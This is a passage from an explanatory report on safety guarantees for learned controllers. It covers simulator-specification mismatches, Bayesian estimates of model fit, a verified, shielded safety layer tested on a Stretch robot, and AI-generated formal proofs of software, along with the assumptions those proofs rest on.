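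The command "faster" also had different meanings in the written specification and the simulator. In the specification, it never reduces the speed. In the simulator, it raised a target speed, and the car braked if it was already going faster than that target. Prebet and colleagues conclude that the simulator, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. All of these gaps are between a model and a simulator, both of which people wrote down in full. Finding the gaps between a model and a real motorway would be harder, because there is no complete description of the motorway to compare the model with.

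### Weakening the guarantee as the assumptions weaken

A monitor gives a yes-or-no answer about each step. Peper and colleagues instead calculate the probability that the whole model fits a new environment. They start with an interval Markov decision process abstracted from recorded runs, and an upper limit β, computed by a model checker, on the probability that a run violates the property. They then record runs in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to calculate how plausible each set of transition probabilities is. The probability that the model fits, 1 − γ, is the total plausibility of all the sets within the model's ranges.

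The new environment fits the model with probability 1 − γ, and if it does, a run there is safe with probability at least 1 − β. As the new data move away from the model, 1 − γ falls, but the engineer doesn't have to discard the guarantee at a fixed cut-off.

Suppose the cart's abstraction allows a skid on at most 3 per cent of brake applications, and the operator moves the cart to a new corridor. If every skid rate is equally plausible at first, the data change the assessment as follows:

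| Skids in the new corridor | Probability that the rate is at most 3% |
|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 59% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 5 in 100 | 8% |

The first two rows have the same skid rate, but with only 100 brake applications the engineer can't tell whether the assumption holds.

Unlike the confidence levels described earlier, these probabilities are degrees of belief about the new corridor, so an engineer who accepts the starting assumption may multiply them. If the probability is 97 per cent for the fit and 99.9 per cent for a safe run in the model, the next run is safe with probability at least about 97 per cent. However, a real abstraction has many ranges, and the guarantee requires all of them to hold. If 100 independent ranges each hold with probability 99.9 per cent, the probability that they all hold is only about 90 per cent.

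A low value doesn't show that the cart is unsafe, since the new floor could fall outside the ranges by having better grip. The method also depends on data that represent the new environment. If the operator records the data in summer, the calculation doesn't account for ice.

### A verified safety layer on a real robot

The studies so far in this section used simulators. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, also tested a verified policy on Stretch, a physical robot that drives around a room on wheels and follows instructions given in words. A large network interprets the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives distance readings from a laser scanner, and it alone chooses the action.

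Only the small network needs verifying. It must follow rules such as "if an obstacle is close in front, don't drive forward" for *every* list of numbers that the large network could send. Before deployment, a verifier divides the small network's inputs into a certified region, where the rules hold, and a remainder. A misunderstood instruction can therefore send the robot to the wrong place, but it can't make the small network break a rule in the certified region. A shield checks actions only in the remainder and replaces the unsafe ones.

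On the real robot, the certified region covered 77.1 per cent of the input space. In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot never collided and completed its task 61.1 per cent of the time. Without the shield, it had the same success rate but collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes.

If there were also 18 episodes without the shield, five of them had collisions. Had the shield made no difference, the chance of all five falling in the unshielded group would be about 2 per cent, so the shield probably helps. But by the zero-failure bound, 18 episodes without a collision allow a true collision rate of up to about 15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so any stronger claim has to rest on the certificate.

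That certificate is itself statistical. It allows the small network to break a rule in up to 0.5 per cent of the certified region, with a stated confidence of 97.6 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is a share of the *volume* of possible inputs, not of the situations that the robot meets. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations per step is at most

ρ · D · V,

where ρ is the 0.5 per cent, V is the share of the input space that is certified, and D is how concentrated the robot's visits are. If the robot visits all inputs equally often, D is 1 and the limit is 0.4 per cent. If it spends all its time in one hundredth of the space, D is at least 100 and the limit is at least 39 per cent. D has the same role here as the density ratio did when the policy changed.

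The rules are also about sensor readings, and Corsi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated. Calibration alone may not be enough. In the simulated version of the task, the scanner sends out 11 beams across a half-circle, which are about 31 cm apart at a distance of one metre, so a chair leg can stand between two beams undetected even when every reading is correct. The method also can't express requirements that depend on things the scanner can't measure, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

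In simulation, shielding eliminated violations in all the tests, but it also lowered the success rate of one version of the robot from 80.1 to 68.2 per cent.

### Cheaper proofs, same assumptions

For decades, the labour of writing proofs limited how much software anyone could verify. This is changing quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the output at a billion lines of proof code. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), which also lists the conditions:

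- The proofs cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, and inputs under 64 MB.
- Each program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget.
- The processor follows a formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and Linux behaves as modelled.
- The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The first two conditions define the domain, as the ten-metre length of the corridor does for the cart. The third corresponds to the second step, from model to environment. The last limits what "safe" means, since a program can satisfy it and still return a wrong answer.

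The RISC-V proof doesn't cover the same library compiled for x86, because that is a different program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V processors but harder to model, and announces a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the code library of the messaging app Signal. A small, well-tested program checks every line, so nobody has to read them. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which people still have to judge for correctness. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, find that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications,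 models and assumptions.

Dickson had expected AI to help more with proving than with modelling the physical world. The software results confirm that AI helps with proving, but they don't test whether it helps less with such modelling, because processors, unlike corridors, come with written specifications.

Proofs that take little compute can still help with the second step indirectly, because an engineer who can run many of them can make weaker assumptions. Instead of proving the cart safe only for brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second, the engineer can cover every value down to 1.2, which includes the fully loaded cart. The policy then has to start braking at about 52 cm instead of 35 cm when the cart is moving at 1 m/s. The engineer still has to measure whether the real brakes ever fall below 1.2.
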